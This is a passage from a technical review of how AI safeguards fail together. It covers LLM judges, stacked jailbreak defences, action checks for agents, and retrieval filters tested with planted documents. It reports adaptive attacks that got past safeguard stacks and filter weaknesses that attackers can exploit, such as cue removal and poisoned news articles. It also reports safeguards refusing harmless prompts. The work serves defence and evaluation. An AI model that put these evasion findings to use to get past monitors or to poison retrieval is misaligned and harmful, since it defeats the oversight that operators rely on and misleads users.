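If a filter and a generator each missed 20% of bad passages, and their misses were as correlated as these judges' errors, they would both miss the same passage at the following rates.

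| Relationship | φ | Bad passages that both miss |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0 | 4.0% |
| Different developers (Scarinci and colleagues) | 0.34 | 9.4% |
| Different developers (Kohli) | 0.39 | 10.2% |
| Two models from one family (Kohli) | 0.44 | 11.0% |
| One model, two prompts (Scarinci and colleagues) | 0.53 | 12.5% |

On the Amazon figures, replacing a second copy of the generator with another developer's model would cut joint failure from 12.5% to 9.4%, a little over a third of the reduction expected if the two models failed independently. On Kohli's figures, replacing a sibling model would cut joint failure by less than one percentage point. Either reduction would disappear if the replacement were a noticeably worse filter.

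Unlike Kohli's panel, Amazon's was more accurate than its best member (95.0% against 92.1%). Three models with one prompt each also did better on average than one model with three prompts (91.8% against 89.9%). So the judges, with a correlation of 0.34, still differed enough for voting to help.

The labels make these results look somewhat better than they should. A computer generated each product description along with a label, and Scarinci and colleagues accepted that label without review whenever the panel's majority agreed with it, which happened for 88.9% of products. If most of the judges and the generated label were wrong in the same way, their shared error was counted as a correct answer. An expert who checked 400 of the accepted labels rejected 3% of them. Labeling mistakes here could therefore hide shared errors, whereas doubtful labels in Kohli's data could create shared errors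 that were not real.

Other measurements fall in or above the same range. *ROPOLL* (Acharya, Pan and Verkhovsky, 2026) reports correlations of 0.45 to 0.53 between judges' failures across panels drawn from 13 open-weight judges.

A much higher figure comes from forecasting. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro to estimate the probabilities of 568 events whose outcomes were already known. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.77. The correlation was 0.78 after Spiro removed questions whose answers the models had probably seen in training. Spiro cites 0.1 to 0.3 as typical for human forecasters.

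The figure of 0.77 is not comparable with φ. Spiro defines an error as the forecast minus the outcome (1 or 0), so both models' errors include the same outcome. Two forecasters who answered "about 50%" to every question, with small independent variations, would have errors correlated at nearly 1 without sharing any particular misconception. All three models overestimated how often events would happen, by 7 to 14 percentage points on average, which is a better sign of a common bias.

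### From judging answers to screening passages

Like the software experiments, these surveys compare models that all do the same task. They don't measure the error that matters most in a RAG system, which is when a model reads a false page correctly and accepts its claims as true. Kohli's judges had to decide whether one statement followed from another, and Amazon's had to decide whether a text supported a fact. A judge that said Germain's hot-dog article supported Germain's title would be right, even though the article is false.

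Relevance judging is closer to what many filters do. *When LLM Judges Inflate Scores* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested four small open models, each from a different developer, on passages that human assessors had already graded for relevance. When choosing between relevant and not relevant, the models were more generous than the assessors in 19% to 45% of cases and stricter in 2% to 11%. Their confidence was about the same whether they accepted a passage wrongly or rightly, so an operator could not catch these errors by discarding low-confidence verdicts.

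All four models thus lean toward letting passages through, which is how a filter misses passages it should block. This does not show that they let the same passages through, and Yu and colleagues did not report how the models' errors overlapped.

Some evidence suggests that models used to judge relevance favour results from related models. In *Re-Rankers as Relevance Judges* (2026), judges made from re-rankers gave the highest ratings to results from their own re-ranker, then to those from re-rankers in the same family, and then to the rest. Balog, Metzler and Qin likewise found in *Rankers, Judges, and Assistants* (2025) that judges based on language models favoured rankers based on language models. These ratings show that related models agree about which passages are relevant, but they do not distinguish shared mistakes from shared good judgment.

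### A taste for machine-written text

If filters and generators both preferred machine-written text, they would tend to fail together on documents that attackers wrote with a language model, even if different companies built the filter and the generator.

Many search models rank machine-written text above human-written text. In *Relevance Supervision Can Teach Neural Retrievers to Prefer LLM-Generated Text*, Huang, Bi and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models on 14 collections that paired human-written passages with machine-written versions of the same meaning. Five of the models were trained on large sets of passages labelled for relevance. These ranked the machine-written versions higher on every collection, though not always by a significant margin. The other eight showed no consistent preference.

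The preference for machine-written text appears to come from training. *Training-Induced Bias Toward LLM-Generated Content in Dense Retrieval* (Xion and Nejdl, 2026) tested a search model called Contriever on a collection of scientific claims. The model at first favoured human-written text, scoring 27.7 for ranking the right human-written passage first and 22.7 for the machine-written version. After training on the MS MARCO collection, it scored 24.0 and 31.0, respectively. Training on machine-written passages also produced a pronounced preference for them.

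Huang and colleagues suggest that search models learn to favour machine-written text because it shares two qualities with the relevant passages in their training data. The passages that people marked as relevant in MS MARCO are on average more fluent and use more specific words than the rest of the collection, and machine-written text differs from human text in the same two ways. However, the correlation between fluency and the models' scores was only about 0.02 to 0.03, and when Xion and Nejdl measured fluency with the search models' own internal representations, it predicted relevance hardly better than chance. Fluency may be part of the cause, but other features of the text probably matter more. Huang and colleagues were able to reduce the preference by balancing the training examples or by removing one component from the models' representation of text.

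It is less clear whether filters made from large language models also favour machine-written passages. The selector built by Zhang and colleagues used MS MARCO's queries but took its labels from Qwen3-32B, so these experiments do not settle whether it has this preference. In a preliminary test, Balog and colleagues found no evidence that language models acting as relevance judges have it. *How Do LLM-Generated Texts Impact Term-Based Retrieval Models?* (2025) cites earlier work finding that simple keyword matching does not consistently favour human-written or machine-written text.

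Evidence is mixed on whether generators favour machine-written text. Ross, van der Vegt and colleagues (2026), in *On the impact of retrieved content representations in RAG pipelines*, cite one experiment in which generators favoured machine-written text over a conflicting retrieved passage even when the machine-written text was wrong, and another in which the preference disappeared on factual questions. In their own experiment, they gave four generators the same documents in 14 forms, including paraphrases by a Llama and a Gemma model, and asked 2,391 questions. Llama 3.1 8B answered 80.0% correctly from the original documents and 79.8% from either set of paraphrases. Accuracy depended most on whether the rewritten text still contained the answer, and generators did no better with text written by a model from their own family.

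All five documents in each prompt of that experiment had the same form, so human-written pages never competed with machine-written ones. The experiment shows that machine-written text is about as easy to use as human-written text, but not which a generator believes when the two conflict. If only the filter prefers machine-written text, machine-written fakes will get past it more often, which raises its miss rate. Being machine-written would not make them more convincing to the generator, so the preference would give the filter and generator no additional reason to fail together.

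## Measurements of stacked safeguards

Operators usually put safeguards in series, so that any one of them can stop a harmful request, whereas a panel of judges votes. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, which Alotaibi and Ahmed posted in August 2026 and revised in November, measures whether seven safeguards in series fail together under attack. Yang measured much the same thing in October 2026 for five safeguards that were not under attack.

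Alotaibi and Ahmed put their safeguards around two older open models with about 7 billion parameters each: Vicuna, which readily complies with harmful requests, and Llama 2, which readily refuses them. Two of the safeguards examine only the wording of a prompt. A likelihood filter flags improbable text, and an anomaly statistic flags odd strings of characters. Two probes (small classifiers) read the model's internal activity at an early and a middle layer. A guard model with 8 billion parameters checks both the prompt and the answer. The other two safeguards change what the model receives. A priming prompt encourages it to refuse, and an aggregator sends it several altered copies of the prompt, then returns a refusal or a compliant answer, whichever was more common.

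The attacker was a program that repeatedly rewrote 100 requests, each for one harmful behaviour, and favoured versions that the safeguard would let through. It attacked each safeguard three times from different random starting points. Without any safeguard, it got harmful answers from Vicuna on 74% of behaviours. The guard model cut that to 3%, and the aggregator cut it to 65%. The other five safeguards made no measurable difference.

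### Three meanings of failing together

Someone who says that two safeguards fail together could mean any of three things, and each needs its own test.

| Question | How Alotaibi and Ahmed tested it | What the result leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Are both vulnerable on the same behaviours? | They attacked each safeguard separately and compared the behaviours on which it failed | Whether any one prompt would beat both |
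| Do both miss the same prompts? | They ran every safeguard on the same 800 prompts | Whether an attacker aiming at both would find more such prompts |
| Does the whole stack fail? | They attacked the assembled stack | Which safeguards share a weakness |

Separate attacks on two safeguards may succeed with different wordings, so they do not show that any one prompt beats both. Two safeguards that share no misses on a fixed set of prompts may still both miss a prompt that an attacker designs to beat them. A stack may rarely fail because one safeguard is strong, so a low failure rate does not show whether the others are diverse. The formula that links φ to joint failure applies only when the safeguards are tested on the same prompts.

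### Two attacks on a model with no safeguards

An attack that relies on random search succeeds partly by luck. To measure how much its results vary, Alotaibi and Ahmed compared the three runs against undefended Vicuna. The correlations between pairs of runs were 0.66, 0.64 and 0.56, an average of 0.62. With no safeguard present, this agreement must come from the behaviours, the attack and the grading. The correlation between two safeguards therefore has to be clearly above 0.62 to suggest that the safeguards themselves share a weakness.

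None of the pairs had a serious shared blind spot. Excluding the guard model leaves 15 pairs, whose correlations across behaviours ranged from 0.49 to 0.65. The highest correlation, between the two probes that read the same network, was only 0.026 above the control, and the control's own three values spanned 0.094. Without the control, a tester could easily have reported that all 15 pairs shared serious blind spots.

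The AI grader's repeated judgments of identical answers correlated at 0.93, so most of the variation between runs came from the attack, not the grading. When a human annotator's labels replaced the grader's on the answers the annotator had reviewed, no pair exceeded the control.

These safeguards are still far from independent and tend to fail on the same behaviours, mostly because some behaviours are easier to get out of Vicuna than others. When Alotaibi and Ahmed controlled for how often each behaviour succeeded against the undefended model, the average correlation fell from 0.585 to 0.171, a 71% drop. Eckhardt and Lee derived the same effect for software.

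The six pairs that include the guard model had correlations (φ) of only 0.01 to 0.11, but low values do not necessarily indicate near-independence when failure rates differ widely. The guard model failed on 3% of behaviours and the likelihood filter on 72%, which limits their φ to about 0.11. The pair reached that limit, so the filter failed on practically every behaviour on which the guard did.

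Alotaibi and Ahmed then tried a different attacker, a language model that read the target's replies and rewrote its own requests. It evaluated about a thirtieth as many candidates as the first and did worse against every safeguard except the guard model, which let through 19% of attacks instead of 3%. The guard model was therefore weaker than the first attack had suggested. The control correlation fell to 0.30, and again no pair's correlation was clearly higher.

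### Blocking what the model would refuse anyway

On the 800 shared prompts, the likelihood filter and the early probe had a φ of exactly 1 because neither blocked any prompts, so the results were the same as with no safeguard. Alotaibi and Ahmed therefore recommend running the undefended model on the same prompts and calculating how each safeguard's results correlate with that model's. For four of the seven safeguards on Vicuna, that correlation was between 0.94 and 1.

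The number of prompts a safeguard blocks can also be a poor guide to how much protection it adds. On Llama 2, the middle probe blocked 514 of the 800 prompts, but its results correlated at 0.965 with those of the undefended model because nearly all the prompts it blocked would have failed anyway. The anomaly statistic blocked only 295, but its results correlated at 0.52 with the undefended model's, so it stopped many prompts that would have worked.

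The same thing happens with no attacker present. Karne (2026), in *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses*, took 647 harmful requests from public benchmarks and wrote three versions of each with the same aim, ranging from indirect to blunt. Google's Gemma-4-31B-IT model complied at least once in eight tries with 12 of the blunt versions and 340 of the indirect ones. Karne then ran seven monitors on the requests, each set to flag 1% of ordinary prompts.

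This experiment resembles a filter and a generator more closely than the others do, because it compares a safeguard's misses with those of the model behind it. Karne does not report φ, but the published rates for the indirect versions are enough to calculate it. Here the monitor misses when it fails to flag a request, and the model misses when it complies.

| Monitor | Reads | Flagged, among requests the model refused | Flagged, among requests it answered | φ | φ as a share of its ceiling |
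|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-safeguard | Text | 63% | 55% | 0.08 | 10% |
| WildGuard | Text | 63% | 47% | 0.16 | 19% |
| Qwen3Guard | Text | 55% | 26% | 0.30 | 35% |
| Llama Guard 3 | Text | 26% | 4% | 0.31 | 72% |
| Latent Guard | Model's activity | 66% | 24% | 0.42 | 45% |
| Linear probe | Model's activity | 67% | 21% | 0.46 | 51% |
| Attention probe | Model's activity | 71% | 22% | 0.49 | 51% |

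All seven monitors did worse on requests where Gemma failed. The three that read Gemma's internal activity had the highest correlations with its failures, although Llama Guard 3's correlation was closest to its maximum possible value. Seven monitors are too few to establish a general rule, but the results are consistent with the concern that a safeguard built from the model it protects shares that model's weaknesses.

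Karne attributes much of the overlap to one cue that the model and the monitors share: they treat blunt wording as a sign of harm, so they rate indirect requests as safer. To test this in Qwen3Guard, Karne shifted its internal activity along the direction that separates blunt from indirect wording, without changing the text. Qwen3Guard then flagged 100% of the indirect requests that Gemma answers, up from 26%. Retraining Qwen3Guard on harmful and harmless requests in all three wordings raised the share it flagged from 24% to 89% on requests held back from training. The first experiment covers only one guard, but it gives unusually direct evidence of a shared cause, and the retraining shows that developers can reduce its effect.

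### The assembled stack under attack

The guard model stops so many attacks that it hides what the other safeguards contribute. Alotaibi and Ahmed therefore removed it and attacked the remaining six as one stack. They first predicted the result by counting the behaviours on which all six safeguards had failed when attacked separately.

| Stack on Vicuna | Best member alone | Predicted | Measured |
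|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood filter and anomaly statistic | 72% | 65% | 72% |
| Both probes | 73% | 67% | 75% |
| Middle probe and priming prompt | 73% | 67% | 76% |
| Anomaly statistic and aggregator | 65% | 59% | 66% |
| Six safeguards without the guard model | 65% | 47% | 57% |
| All seven safeguards | 3% | 2% | 2% |

The attack succeeded against the six-layer stack on 57% of behaviours, compared with a predicted 47%. Adding five safeguards to the best single one lowered the success rate by about 7 percentage points, less than half the predicted reduction. No two-layer stack performed better than its stronger layer alone. With the guard model included, too few attacks succeeded to distinguish the stack's performance from that of the guard alone.

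Testing the safeguards separately made the stacks look safer than they were. Alotaibi and Ahmed attribute the gap to interactions between the safeguards, but random variation between attack runs may account for much of it. If two runs against undefended Vicuna each succeeded on 74% of behaviours, with a correlation of 0.62 between their outcomes, both would succeed on about 67%. The same method would predict that stacking two safeguards that do nothing cuts attack success by seven points. The likelihood filter and the anomaly statistic came close to doing nothing, and stacking them reduced attack success by seven points less than predicted.

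The result on Llama 2 was similar. The attack succeeded on 15% of behaviours with no safeguards and on 6.3% with six, where the predicted rate was 1.3%. It succeeded on 5.3% with the priming prompt alone, and in none of 300 attempts with all seven safeguards.

An earlier version of the paper reported the opposite for Vicuna. The six-layer stack let nothing through, although the separate tests had predicted 19%, because the search never found a prompt that passed every layer. For the revision, Alotaibi and Ahmed set the thresholds on different text and started each search from prompts that already worked on the undefended model. The reversal shows how easily a weak search can lead researchers to overestimate a stack's protection.

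### One rule layer and four model judges

AI agents can run commands, delete files and change settings, so some systems check each proposed action before it runs. Yang tested five such checks on 1,119 labelled actions from three collections. One check was a rule layer that matches text patterns, and the other four were language models acting as judges, three from Anthropic and one from OpenAI. 560 of the actions should have been blocked, 379 were harmless, and 180 called only for a warning. Yang left the warning cases out of the error rates.

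All five checks judged the same actions, and no attacker adapted the actions to get past them. The experiment therefore tests whether safeguards miss the same inputs, but does not test what happens when someone searches for inputs that get past several at once.

The Claude Haiku and Claude Opus judges each missed 59 of the 560 dangerous actions, or 10.5%. If their misses were independent, both would miss about six of the same actions, or 1.1%. In fact, they both missed 29, or 5.2%. The rule layer missed 75, more than either judge, but Haiku missed only nine of those. An operator who already had Haiku would therefore catch 20 more of the dangerous actions by adding the rules than by adding Opus.

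These figures use a lenient count, in which an action counts as caught even if a check only referred it to a human. Yang also gives a strict count, in which only blocked actions count as caught. The OpenAI judge referred 47 of the 560 actions to a human, so it missed 1.4% under the lenient count and 9.8% under the strict one. Five of Yang's conclusions changed with the counting rule, and each time the lenient count favored the judge that often deferred. The strict count is the more cautious choice for a system with no human reviewer.

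The strict results are below as $n_{\text{mult}}$, the number of independent layers that would produce the observed rate of joint misses.

| Stack | $n_{\text{mult}}$ | Minimum possible |
|---|---|---|
| Any two judges | 1.22 to 1.44 | 1.02 to 1.17 |
| Three judges from Anthropic | 1.46 | 1.13 |
| All four judges | 1.65 | 1.13 |
| Rule layer and one judge | 1.86 to 2.09 | 1.01 to 1.09 |

Four judges were thus equivalent to fewer independent layers than one judge and a set of text patterns. Using another company's model did little to change this. Yang added a DeepSeek judge on two of the three collections, and its pairs with the other judges were equivalent to 1.26 to 1.34 layers. The median φ was 0.43 between two judges and 0.01 between a judge and the text patterns.

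### Low correlation without proof of independence

A correlation near zero in one sample does not prove that two checks fail independently. To test for independence, Yang set a limit in advance on how much a miss by one check could change the odds of a miss by the other. A pair passed only if the data ruled out a change of more than a factor of two in either direction. No rule-and-judge pair passed after correction for multiple tests. For the rules and the OpenAI judge under the lenient count, the data were compatible with anything from a roughly threefold reduction in the odds to a tenfold increase.

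All four rule pairs passed a looser test, which required φ to lie between −0.3 and 0.3. Yang rejected this test because a pair of judges whose misses were clearly related also passed it. The data support only the conclusion that no correlation between the rules and the judges was detectable.

Mixing rules and judges had a much smaller advantage on a collection of risky shell scripts from another team. Each check missed most of the 558 scripts that all the judges had assessed. Pairs that combined rules with a judge still came closer to full independence, but they were only 43% to 49% of the way there from the minimum, compared with 11% to 19% for pairs of judges. The smaller advantage is another reason for caution, because Yang built the rule layer and the three main collections came from the same project.

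A check that is often wrong also adds limited protection, even if it fails on different cases from its partner. The rules missed about 6% of dangerous actions in two of the three collections, but 52.9% in the third, which covers cloud services, identity systems and automated software builds that the default rules were not written for. Even if its failures were independent of its partner's, a layer with that miss rate would let through about half of what the partner missed. On that collection, stacks of rules and a judge beat pairs of judges in only one of 12 comparisons under the strict count, compared with all 12 on another collection.

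A check's accuracy by itself did not predict how much it would add:

- Yang took each possible trio of judges and added either the rules or the remaining judge. Summed over the four trios, the rules caught 86 further dangerous actions and the remaining judge caught 22.
- A set of extra rules for cloud services reduced the rule layer's own misses by 20% but added nothing to any rule-and-judge pair. The judges had already caught every action that the new rules caught.
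- Another rule engine missed 85.7% of dangerous actions when used alone, yet it still caught nine that the trios missed, again summed over all four.

The cloud rules improved the rule layer and made its errors more like the judges'. On the collection they were written for, they removed the rule layer's easier misses, so it shared a larger proportion of its remaining misses with each judge. A RAG team could get the same result by improving a filter on passages that its generator already resists.

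### The price in false refusals

Each safeguard can also block harmless requests. Alotaibi and Ahmed tested this on 100 harmless prompts written as counterparts to the harmful ones. Vicuna refused 8 of them with no safeguards. The guard model raised that number to 26, and the priming prompt raised it to 39.

When the seven safeguards were tested one at a time, at least one of them led to a refusal on 60 prompts. When all seven ran together, the stack refused 83, including 23 that no safeguard had refused alone. The priming prompt and the aggregator change the model's input and output, so the other safeguards were checking different material in the full stack. The full stack was barely more secure than the guard model alone, which had refused about a third as many harmless prompts.

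Correlation can be an advantage here, because a second safeguard that refuses the same harmless requests as the first adds few new refusals. In separate tests, the seven safeguards together refused 60 prompts, compared with the 81 they would have refused if their refusals had been independent. Interactions between the safeguards eliminated that reduction when they were assembled into a stack.

The stack refused 398 of another 400 harmless prompts that were chosen because they resemble harmful ones. Neither set represents ordinary traffic, so an operator can't use these rates to estimate how many everyday requests the stack would refuse.

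Other stacks reduce usefulness much less. In *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks*, Luo and Han (2026) tested 15 defences and selected combinations that kept answers useful. On GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, the two larger combinations cut attack success by 92% to 100% and refused about 8% of 250 harmless prompts. A lighter stack of two guard models cut attack success by 85% to 90% and refused 1.2%. Without defences, neither GPT-5.4-mini nor Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite refused any of the harmless prompts.

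However, Luo and Han chose attacks that had succeeded against undefended models, not attacks designed to beat these defences, so the results probably overstate protection against an attacker who studies the stack. The models, safeguards and harmless prompts also differ from those that Alotaibi and Ahmed used, so it is unclear why the refusal rate on harmless prompts was so much lower. Still, the results show that a stack need not refuse most harmless requests.

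Luo and Han's averages give a rough idea of correlation, although they do not measure it. In earlier tests on Vicuna and GPT-3.5, the two guard models in the lighter stack cut attack success by 54% and 80% separately and by 87% together. If the two guards failed independently, the combined reduction would be about 91%.

Karne used a stricter comparison, allowing each monitor or combination to flag the same share of ordinary prompts, 1%. The test used 344 requests that Gemma refused when they were worded bluntly but answered when they were worded more softly. The best single monitor missed 153 of these requests. When a flag from any one monitor was enough, the best pair missed 163 and all seven together missed 184. One pair did better when its two scores were averaged, missing 133.

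The pairs' disappointing results came mostly from the limit on false alarms, which forced each monitor in a pair to become more lenient. Karne attributes the results mainly to shared blind spots, and 15 of the 21 pairs did miss more requests together than independence would predict, but the excess was never more than 23 requests. Even if its monitors' misses had been independent, the best pair would have missed 149 requests, only four fewer than the best single monitor.

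### The share due to difficulty

Neither Alotaibi and Ahmed nor Yang could determine how much of the correlation comes from difficult inputs and how much from shared defects. For Vicuna, the estimated share from difficult inputs was 71% with one statistical method and 83% with another. With the first method, the share was 48% under the language-model attacker and 34% on Llama 2.

Yang measured an action's difficulty by how many of the other checks got it wrong. Difficulty accounted for between 31.8% and 61.8% of the judges' excess joint misses, depending on which checks were used to measure it and how referrals were counted. Including the rule layer among those checks lowered the share, because a text pattern's failures are a poor guide to what is hard for a language model. Yang also tested whether the judges shared a weakness to disguised commands, but these got past two judges at once less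 often than plain commands did.

An operator therefore cannot tell from these experiments whether replacing one safeguard in a particular pair would reduce the overlap much.

Yang's φ of 0.43 does not show that the judges are more diverse than the safeguards tested by Alotaibi and Ahmed, whose average φ was 0.585. Alotaibi and Ahmed's figure describes behaviours under separate attacks, where a failure is a harmful answer, while Yang's describes verdicts on identical actions, where a failure is a wrong verdict. Miss rates also affect how large φ can be, and most of the safeguards on Vicuna failed about three-quarters of the time, while most of the judges missed roughly a tenth of dangerous actions.

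Yang also had no control like the repeated attacks on the undefended model. Fixed actions involve no random search, but a judge may still give different verdicts on the same action. When each Anthropic judge assessed about 100 cases one at a time instead of in batches, 6% to 12% of its miss labels changed under the lenient count. With misses this rare, that much inconsistency could make even a judge's correlation with itself fairly low. A better control would run each judge twice under the same conditions and compare its correlation with itself to the correlations between different judges.

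### From safeguards to retrieval filters

None of these safeguards filters the web pages a generator reads, and none of the experiments measures whether a model accepts false claims from a page. The correlations therefore cannot serve as estimates of the correlation between a filter's failures and a generator's, though the methods are easier to apply to that case.

The three questions have counterparts in retrieval: whether a filter and a generator are vulnerable to the same false claims, whether they miss the same pages, and whether an attacker can get a false answer out of the whole system.

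Calculating φ already requires running the generator with the filter off. Repeating an attack on the unfiltered generator would add a control like the one for undefended Vicuna.

Yang's results give some support to filters that check where a page came from, which resemble the rule layer. Zhang and colleagues' distilled selector and the language model behind it look more like a pair of judges. But a source check could also work poorly on unfamiliar sites, as the rules did on unfamiliar actions.

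The false-refusal rates apply least well to retrieval filters, because a safeguard that blocks a request leaves the user with no answer, while a filter that drops a good page may leave other pages with the same information. In *The Price of Safety*, Bhowmik (2026) tested a similar filter in an AI agent that stores memories of past conversations, none of which had been planted. Before the agent answered a question, its own model judged each retrieved memory and dropped any that seemed untrustworthy.

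The filter dropped 2.2% of the memories it judged, and 14.9% of questions lost at least one memory. A blind audit of 50 dropped memories found a reason in the content for only two of the decisions. The agent's accuracy still changed by only 0.6 percentage points, well within the margin of error. Bhowmik then combined the filter with three checks on incoming text. The extra computation equaled the sum of what each part added, but two of the checks never blocked anything, so the stack effectively consisted of the filter and one check.

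Here the same model acts as both filter and generator, which is the arrangement most prone to joint failure. The test contained no planted memories, so it shows the drawbacks of such a filter on ordinary material but not whether the filter would stop a memory that could fool the agent.

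## Tests of retrieval filters against planted documents

Several teams tested retrieval pipelines in 2026 by planting documents that contained false claims. These experiments come closest to showing whether a filter blocks documents that would mislead the generator. The two most detailed ones don't report a miss correlation (φ), but they show how a filter can change the evidence the generator receives, sometimes for the worse.

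### Planted news and a relevance filter

In *The Corroboration Illusion*, Lu and Zhang (2026) tested systems that forecast events by reading the news. They used 500 yes-or-no questions with known outcomes and a collection of 17.4 million news articles. For each question, a language model wrote search queries, and the search returned the 20 closest articles from the 60 days before the forecast date. The model rated each article's relevance from 1 to 6 and dropped those with low ratings. It then summarised the rest and made five forecasts, and the system reported the median.

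The rating step is a retrieval filter. Lu and Zhang name only one model for each of their three systems, so the same model seems to have rated the articles and made the forecasts in each system.

| System | Filter and forecaster | Articles kept | Shift from neutral articles | Shift from planted articles | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient Qwen | Qwen2.5-7B | Rated 4 or higher, at most 10 | 3.6 points | 21.5 points | 17.9 points |
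| Strict Qwen | Qwen2.5-7B, told to give weight to base rates | Rated 5 or higher, at most 5 | 7.0 points | 29.0 points | 22.1 points |
| Hermes | Hermes-3-Llama-3.1-8B | Same as lenient Qwen | 2.9 points | 15.7 points | 12.7 points |

Qwen2.5-7B also wrote the planted articles, five for each question. In the runs shown here, all five supported the answer "yes". The search found 84% of them, and the filter gave them an average rating of 5.8, compared with 3.4 for genuine articles. The lenient system's forecast rose from 15% to 95% on the question of whether the cryptocurrency company Tether would become insolvent in 2025.

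The filter roughly followed its instructions, which were to rate how relevant the article was, not whether it was true. An article written to settle a question is highly relevant to that question, so the high ratings are weak evidence that Qwen has trouble recognizing false articles.

Any extra article on the topic tended to raise these models' forecasts, even if it took no side. Lu and Zhang measured this effect by adding five balanced articles per question instead of the planted, one-sided ones. With the lenient system, the planted articles raised 74% of the forecasts that had been below 50% to above it, and the balanced articles raised 30%. The false content therefore does not account for the full 74%.

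The attack also worked across model families. The articles written by Qwen moved 76% of the eligible Hermes forecasts above 50%, compared with 32% for balanced articles. The average shift was smaller than with either Qwen system, but an attacker didn't need to know which model would read the articles. Lu and Zhang didn't pair a Qwen filter with a Hermes forecaster or the reverse, so the experiment can't show whether a filter from a different model family than the forecaster would have helped.

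There is also not enough information to calculate φ, because that would require forecasts based on the articles that the filter dropped. For the lenient system, φ would hardly matter. The search returned about 4.2 of the five planted articles per question, and the filter kept 4.1 of those, or about 98%, so it added almost no protection, whether or not it and the generator tend to fail together.

All three systems were weak forecasters. Lu and Zhang measured accuracy with the Brier score, the average squared difference between forecast and outcome, where lower is better. The best of the three scored 0.184 without an attack, while answering 15% to every question would have scored 0.127. Lu and Zhang acknowledge that larger models may be less influenced by news reports.

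### How a stricter filter can raise the planted share

Without an attack, the strict Qwen system was more accurate than the lenient one, with a Brier score of 0.184 compared with 0.250, but planted articles moved the strict system's forecasts further. Lu and Zhang attribute this to the share of kept articles that were planted, which they put at 3.7 of 5 for the strict system and 4.1 of 10 for the lenient one.

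On these figures, going from the lenient filter to the strict one reduced the number of planted articles from 4.1 to 3.7 and genuine ones from 5.9 to 1.3. The planted share therefore rose from 41% to 74%, even though the filter's miss rate fell.

The same arithmetic applies to any filter. Let $s$ be the planted share of the passages that reach it, $m$ its miss rate on planted passages and $f$ the fraction of genuine passages that it wrongly drops. The planted share of what it keeps is

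$$s' = \frac{s\,m}{s\,m + (1-s)(1-f)}.$$

This is lower than $s$ only if $m < 1-f$, meaning that planted passages must be less likely than genuine ones to pass the filter. A relevance filter easily fails this condition when an attacker tailors passages to the question.

Testing the filter and the generator separately wouldn't reveal the effect, because the filter misses a smaller share of planted passages even as the new mixture makes the generator more likely to fail on those that get through.

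Lu and Zhang's comparison probably overstates the change in the planted share. The lenient system could keep at most 10 articles and the other at most 5, but the lenient system may often have kept fewer. In a related test with five planted articles, Lu and Zhang describe making about seven forecasts, one for each kept article and one with no article. That suggests around six articles were kept. If so, the planted share was already near 70% under the lenient filter.

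Besides its different rating threshold, the strict system had different forecasting instructions and a lower limit on the number of articles. The lower limit alone could raise the share of planted articles if they had the highest ratings. The experiment doesn't separate the effects of these three differences.

Results within the lenient system give some further evidence that the planted share matters. Forecasts moved more as planted articles made up more of the kept text, and the average shift reached 39 points when they made up at least three-quarters of it. But forecasts on questions with little genuine coverage may also be easier to sway for other reasons.

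The strict system's forecasts were better to begin with, so a larger shift did not always make them worse than the lenient system's. When all the planted articles supported "yes", the strict system's Brier score was 0.432, slightly better than the lenient system's 0.451. When the articles argued against each system's original forecast, the strict system scored 0.372, slightly worse than the lenient system's 0.346.

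### Missing false alarms and fragile scores

The fraction of genuine passages that a filter drops measures its safety as well as its usefulness, but many evaluations leave it out. In *Ranking Is Not Deciding*, Kumar and Sahaym (2026) surveyed 21 published evaluations of defences against planted documents and found that 12 gave no false-alarm rate for the setting the defence would use.

Filters vary widely in the share of genuine documents they wrongly remove. When Kumar and Sahaym ran a set of defences on the same candidate documents, a perplexity filter removed 0.3% of the genuine ones, while a filter that looks for contradictions between documents removed 42%. The contradiction filter would have to remove more than 42% of planted documents to reduce their share of what the generator reads.

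Published miss rates can also depend on how the testers made their planted documents. Kumar and Sahaym rebuilt a filter designed by Cheng and colleagues and found that it missed 19.1% of one well-known set of planted documents. When they removed one superficial cue from those documents and left the false claims unchanged, the filter missed 76.3%. The search still returned 93% of the altered documents. At least eight of the 21 evaluations used documents with that cue, and five others used documents with a different giveaway.

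Suppose half of the retrieved passages are planted and a filter wrongly drops 10% of the genuine ones. If the filter misses 19.1% of the planted passages, their share falls from 50% to about 18%. If it misses 76.3%, their share falls only to 46%, so an operator who assumed the lower miss rate would greatly underestimate the share of planted passages reaching the generator.

The same problem can be hidden by another measure that researchers often report, the probability that a filter scores a random planted document as more suspicious than a random genuine one. A filter also needs a cut-off for deciding which documents to drop, and this measure doesn't test it. Kumar and Sahaym changed the length of the planted documents in one collection but left the false claims alone. Their own experimental filter still ranked a planted document above a genuine one about 95% of the time, but at its existing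 cut-off it missed 98.6% of the planted documents.

Moving the cut-off so that the filter wrongly removed 5% of genuine documents reduced the share of planted documents it missed to 32.1%. An operator would have to notice the change before making that adjustment. An attacker who knew how the filter worked got 97.7% of planted documents past it, and Kumar and Sahaym do not recommend the filter as a defence.

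These results are a reason for caution about low attack rates reported elsewhere. *GuardRAG*, for example, reports average attack success of 0.8% to 8.0% on three sets of questions under the PoisonedRAG attack. Such figures show a filter can stop a known attack, but TriShieldRAG, the three-layer system built by Mohanty and colleagues, also did that before the attacker adapted.

### Why TriShieldRAG's later layers failed together

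In the standard attack on Natural Questions, a set of real search queries, TriShieldRAG's first layer blocked planted documents on 99 of 100 questions, which left little for the trust filter and the three-model vote behind it to catch. When the attacker evaded the first layer, these later layers gave little or no protection. Compared with no defence, attack success was six points higher on Natural Questions and one point lower on HotpotQA, at 85% instead of 86%.

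The second layer calculates a trust score for each document $d$:

$$\mathrm{trust}(d) = 0.45\,\mathrm{source}(d) + 0.35\,\mathrm{consistency}(d) + 0.20\,\mathrm{relevance}(d).$$

Consistency measures how many of a document's words also occur in the other retrieved documents. Mohanty and colleagues expected genuine documents to score higher as long as they were in the majority. But planted documents that all support one false claim share more vocabulary than independent pages usually do, so they can score higher than genuine documents even when outnumbered.

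Mohanty and colleagues measured the share of planted documents at which this happens. They had predicted 0.5 for all three datasets but found 0.214 on Natural Questions, 0.251 on HotpotQA and 0.558 on MS MARCO. One planted document among five retrieved makes the share 0.2, just below the Natural Questions threshold. They also tried to predict the threshold from the vocabulary overlap within each group of documents, but the formula failed on MS MARCO and they rejected it. An operator would therefore have to measure the threshold on each collection.

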